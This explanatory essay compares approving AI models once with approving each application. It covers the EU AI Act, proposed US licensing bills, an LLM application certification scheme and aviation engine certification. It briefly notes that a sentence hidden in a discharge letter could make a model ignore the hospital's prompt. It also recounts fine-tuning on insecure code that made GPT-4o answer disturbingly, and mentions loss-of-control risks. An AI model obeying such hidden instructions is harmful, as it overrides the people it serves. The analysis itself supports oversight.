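Access to those records would change the system as well as its inputs. A version that reads a patient's recent blood tests could refuse renewals that the current version approves, so the state would have to count its errors separately. The pilot can produce that evidence if clinicians review the refusals and a random sample of approvals, and follow up with the patients whose drugs were no longer right for them.

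## Approving a model once or each application: laws and proposals

Medicine had agencies for approving products long before language models appeared, but most other fields have nothing similar. A company can usually sell schools or insurers a product built on a general-purpose model without anyone's permission. Lawmakers who want to change this can assess the model once, before anyone builds on it, or assess each product and use separately, and the European Union does some of each.

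### Europe's two layers

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI by its intended purpose. It banned a few purposes, put heavy duties on a list of "high-risk" ones and left most of the rest alone. The high-risk list includes hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, as well as AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices.

The maker of a high-risk system must identify the risks of its intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose, keep logs, and design it so that a person can supervise it. For most uses on the list, makers check their own compliance. The evidence is therefore a scoped evaluation, much like the hospital's test on 1,000 letters, plus a risk analysis and documentation.

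The EU's draft AI Act had no good place for a model without a fixed purpose. National governments were already discussing how to extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The EU then "scrambled" to change the draft, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for foundation models. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on models and preferred codes of conduct. In December, negotiators agreed on a second layer of duties that apply to a model whatever its use and increase with its capability.

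The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy on copyright, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The EU's Code of Practice concentrates on four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. A developer could therefore meet all these requirements without testing whether the model gets drug doses right.

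Neither layer requires a developer to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model. The developer must notify the Commission that its model has reached the systemic-risk level, and the Commission can then evaluate the model, demand changes or restrict its sale.

The newer duties, on general-purpose models, took effect first. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines under them since August 2026. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties on high-risk systems were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments agreed to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. A company that sells a hiring tool in Europe therefore does not yet have to test it under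 the Act, while the developer of the model inside it already has duties. For now, the Act produces evidence about models and very little about their uses, although the first draft was meant to do roughly the opposite.

### What the product maker learns from the developer

The company with the hiring tool will eventually have to show that the tool works, and only the model's developer has some of the information it needs to do so. The Act requires the developer to share information with companies that build on its model. The required minimum includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of product it can go into, its version, the format and maximum length of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

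Test results are not on that list. Developers of systemic-risk models record them in a separate file, which they show to regulators on request. The Act does require, in general terms, that the information give the product maker a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a maker could argue that it should include known failures. Developers who sign the Code also agree to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days. But a maker has to know what to request, and it may not think to ask about the faults that would be most useful to know.

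### When somebody changes the model

A company that fine-tunes a model might change it enough to take on a model developer's duties, but only for what it changed. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model.

Very few companies will get anywhere near the line. Suppose somebody repeats the experiment in which 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o give disturbing answers to unrelated questions. If the examples average 500 tokens (pieces of words) and the model has 100 billion parameters, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

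$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (6{,}000 \times 500) = 1.8 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, the line is nearly two million times higher.

The Commission had a good reason to set the threshold there, since a low one would make thousands of small firms model developers, with duties they couldn't carry out. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. If the altered model goes into a high-risk product, the product's maker will have to test it anyway. A shop's chatbot is not high-risk, so no one would have a clear duty to look for a broad fault introduced by fine-tuning, and it could go unnoticed.

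Somebody can also become responsible without changing the model's weights. If the hospital's personnel office uses a general chatbot to rank applicants for nursing posts, the hospital can count as the maker of a high-risk system under the Act, because it gave the chatbot a high-risk purpose. This rule fits the evidence on changes of use better than the rule on computation does, because the model is the same as before but nobody has tested it on job applications.

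### Proposals for approving the model first

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes that developers of foundation models notify a regulator of large training runs and get approval before selling the model. The burden of proof would be on developers, and outsiders would audit the model as part of the process. The report used interviews with 20 experts and a literature review to work out what regulators of foundation models could learn from the FDA, particularly from how it handles the riskiest medical devices.

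In critical or high-risk areas, the institute wanted a second approval gate for the application, and it wanted existing agencies to approve sets of uses in their own fields. It also acknowledged that the FDA largely assesses safety and efficacy "in narrow contexts", so the agency's methods might miss a general-purpose model's unexpected capabilities. This is a serious weakness in the analogy with the FDA, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A regulator that copied the FDA's approval procedure would still lack an adequate way to test such a model.

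The U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) proposed a federal testing programme whose stated purpose was to give Congress data for later rules. By September 2026 many campaigners wanted the rules themselves. A letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits, and complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do".

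Three bills now propose something of this kind, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and what a model has to pass.

Under the licensing scheme in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, independent organisations would assess an advanced model, and the developer would need approval before releasing it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The original bill of July 2026 required risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer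 bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including use by the developer's own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and the government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. Celeste Maloy, one of the bill's sponsors, wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, press release, 2026).

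Approval under any of these bills would mean that assessors had not found the model unacceptably dangerous. It would not be evidence that the model is good at anything. This claim is much narrower than the word "approved" suggests, and much easier to support, because it can rest on tests for a few dangerous capabilities. But those tests are only as reliable as the testers' methods for eliciting the capabilities. If a model does have them, its approval has to rest on safeguards and covers only the products that keep those safeguards.

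In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology argues that such a gate, as proposed in an earlier blueprint, would bind only "in proportion to" the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing. The SAFE AI Act would use government testers, and the other two bills would use private assessors.

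### Certificates for one application

Application-level schemes can take the form of certification as well as law. *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying one property of one application at a time, such as security, fairness or readability. A certification authority writes a plan of checks, an accredited laboratory carries them out, and the authority signs a certificate if the results support the property.

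The checks can examine how the developer trained the model, how somebody adapted it to the task, how it responds to prompts, and what happens to its output in the finished product. The plan branches because a language model may do a job acceptably in several ways. Suppose an application writes configuration files for online services, and the laboratory asks it for a service that stays up when a machine fails. If the file runs several copies of the service, the laboratory next checks whether it directs traffic between them. If the file uses an automatic load balancer instead, the laboratory checks whether it sets a minimum and maximum number of copies. The application passes if it succeeds on at least one complete route through the plan.

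Bena and colleagues tried this on three parts of a tool that inspects the security of cloud computing systems. The first part picks the most relevant inspections from a list. The property was resilience to order bias, meaning that the picks should not depend on the order of the list. The researchers shuffled the list, ran the request again and calculated

$$\text{bias} = 1 - \frac{\text{picks that appear in both answers}}{\text{number of picks}}$$

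The average bias was 0.52 with the best of four models and 0.76 with the worst. A program that picked at random would score about 0.79 on the same mix of list lengths, so the worst model's choices were hardly more stable than chance. The scheme leaves the authority to set the limit that decides whether either application gets a certificate. A buyer who sees "resilience to order bias" on a certificate would need to look up the number.

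The second part explains inspection results to non-experts. It failed the readability test with all four prompts the researchers tried, because it used too many unfamiliar words.

The third part writes configuration files, and its result depends more on the pass rule than on the model. The laboratory generated ten files with each of four prompts of varying detail, and passed the application if at least one of the ten files was secure. With Qwen3-Coder, all ten files were secure for every prompt. With the older Code Llama, the application passed with two of the prompts, although only four of the ten files were secure for one prompt and one of the ten for the other.

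That rule is reasonable for a product that writes ten files, checks them automatically and uses a secure one. If the product instead uses the first file it writes, the application could be certified as secure even though nine out of ten files it uses are insecure. The certificate is evidence about the application only if the test and the product choose among outputs in the same way.

Bena and colleagues leave the rules on how a certificate ends to later work, but their results suggest that a new model or a new prompt could void one. Changing the model turned a failure into a pass, and so did changing only the amount of detail in the prompt. Either change should therefore at least require the laboratory to repeat the checks, which it can do because the certificate includes the plan. Under the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems will similarly need a new assessment after a "substantial modification",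 which roughly means a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

Under the scheme, an application-level assessor may be unable to examine how a model was trained. If the developer keeps the training secret, the laboratory drops that part of the plan or judges it from whatever documents exist. Most buyers of commercial models would also lack access to this information.

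### Why an engine can have its own certificate

Aviation regulators approve both the component and the product. An engine maker can get a certificate for an engine before any aircraft carries it. Under American rules, the engine has to run for 150 hours on a fixed schedule of power settings, keep working after taking in rain and hail, cope with ingesting birds, and contain the fragments if a fan blade breaks off at full speed. The maker also has to write an installation manual with limits on things like the load on the mountings, and list what its safety analysis assumes about equipment and maintenance outside its control.

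The aircraft maker then has to install the engine within those limits, show in flight that it doesn't stall or flame out, and show that the aircraft stays safe if an engine fails. Because the engine is already certified, the aircraft maker doesn't have to repeat the bird tests, but it still has to do the flight tests.

This division works for several reasons. An engine does the same job on every aircraft. Only a few things pass between the engine and the aircraft, such as fuel, air, thrust, heat, vibration and control signals, and engineers can measure all of them. An engine has fairly few serious ways to fail, so the aircraft maker can design for each one. And the engine maker can't change a certified engine's design without approval.

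Even so, failures can occur where the aircraft and its engines meet. In January 2008 both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost thrust just before landing at Heathrow. Investigators concluded that ice had probably built up in the aircraft's fuel system, come loose and restricted the flow of fuel at a heat exchanger on each engine. The certification rules for the aircraft and engine fuel systems did not account for this because nobody had recognised the risk.

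A language model's boundary, with text going in and text coming out, is simpler than an engine's only in form. A developer can specify the maximum length of the text, the format and the version, but cannot set upper and lower limits on the text's meaning. Two letters of the same length can differ in every way that matters. Unlike fuel, text can also contain instructions, so a sentence hidden in a discharge letter might lead the model to ignore the hospital's own prompt.

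A product maker could still copy the rule that the aircraft must stay safe when an engine fails. The hospital, for example, could put an ordinary program between the dosing adviser and the ward to reject any dose above the drug formulary's maximum for the patient's weight. The program would stop a tenfold overdose of a drug with a tight limit. Its test results would remain valid when the supplier replaced the model, because the program doesn't depend on the model. It would not stop a plausible dose of the wrong drug, so the hospital would still need to know how often the adviser makes that mistake.

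### Cost, access and shared faults

The best argument for assessing the model itself is that it avoids repeating the same work. Suppose a thorough test for dangerous capabilities costs £2 million, a test of one product costs £100,000, and 500 products use the model. If every product maker had to do both, the total would be £1.05 billion. Testing the model once and each product separately would cost £52 million. The saving comes from not repeating the capability test, which would give much the same result each time. A regulator could save the remaining £50 million only by accepting the model's result in place of the product tests, and the evidence from hospital notes, freelance work and real users weighs against doing that.

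Cost is also an argument against a demanding approval process. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that expensive compliance could reduce the number of developers and benefit large, established companies. That is a reason to require approval only for the most capable models, as the American bills do, but it has little bearing on whether the test results are true.

A model's developer controls access to its training data and weights, while the people who make and use a product built on it can see how the product works in practice. Each group should therefore run the tests that its access allows. A law that gave all the testing duties to one group would produce weak evidence on the questions the other is better placed to answer, however strict its penalties.

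Testing each product separately can miss harms that involve several products, such as an attack planned by asking a chatbot for one step and a coding assistant for another. A model that only the developer's own staff use might be the most capable in existence, but it has no application for a regulator to approve. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would cover such a model.

Faults in a shared model are another example. Suppose 200 hospitals each use their own dosing adviser, and each adviser has a 1 per cent chance per year of developing a serious fault. If the faults are independent, about two hospitals a year will have one, and the other hospitals can help treat their patients. If all 200 products use the same model and the fault is in the model, the expected number is still two a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 200 fail together. Testing one product can't distinguish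 between these two cases. A regulator could if it knew which products used which model, though somebody would still have to find the fault. The regulator wouldn't need an approval gate to know this. A register of models and products, along with a duty to report failures, might provide most of the benefit at much lower cost.

Frequent updates make application-level approval difficult. If a developer updates its model four times a year, a model regulator has to do four assessments, while 500 companies that each make a product with the model have to do 2,000 between them. Model-level approval is much more practical, but it only establishes that the new version is no more dangerous in the ways the regulator tested, not that a particular application, such as a hospital's allergy check, still works.

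Product makers can reduce the burden by contracting for a fixed version and moving to a new one only after testing it. They can also give the old and new versions the same questions and mark only the answers that differ. If the two versions of the allergy check agree on 990 of 1,000 letters that a pharmacist has already marked, the product maker can work out the new version's error rate on those letters by checking only the ten disagreements. Comparing versions this way works less well for free-form advice, because nearly every answer will differ in wording and somebody has to decide which differences matter.

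The last objection to approving a model is that people will read too much into the approval. This is plausible because people who see a model succeed at one task tend to expect it to succeed at others, and an official stamp could easily have the same effect. The AI Act partly avoids this problem, since high-risk systems will carry the CE mark used on products such as toys, but there is no such mark for general-purpose models. No one has proposed a mark for models licensed under the American MONITOR Act either, but a supplier could still advertise that its model is federally approved.

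Certificates for applications can mislead too, as the one secure file in ten shows, and so can certificates for companies. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how an organisation runs its AI work, and a firm can hold a certificate under it while selling a product that gives wrong drug doses. For protection, a buyer needs a statement of what the assessors tested, on which version, and with what result. A hospital that reads "no serious help with biological weapons, version 5.2, safeguards on" is unlikely to mistake it for evidence about penicillin doses.
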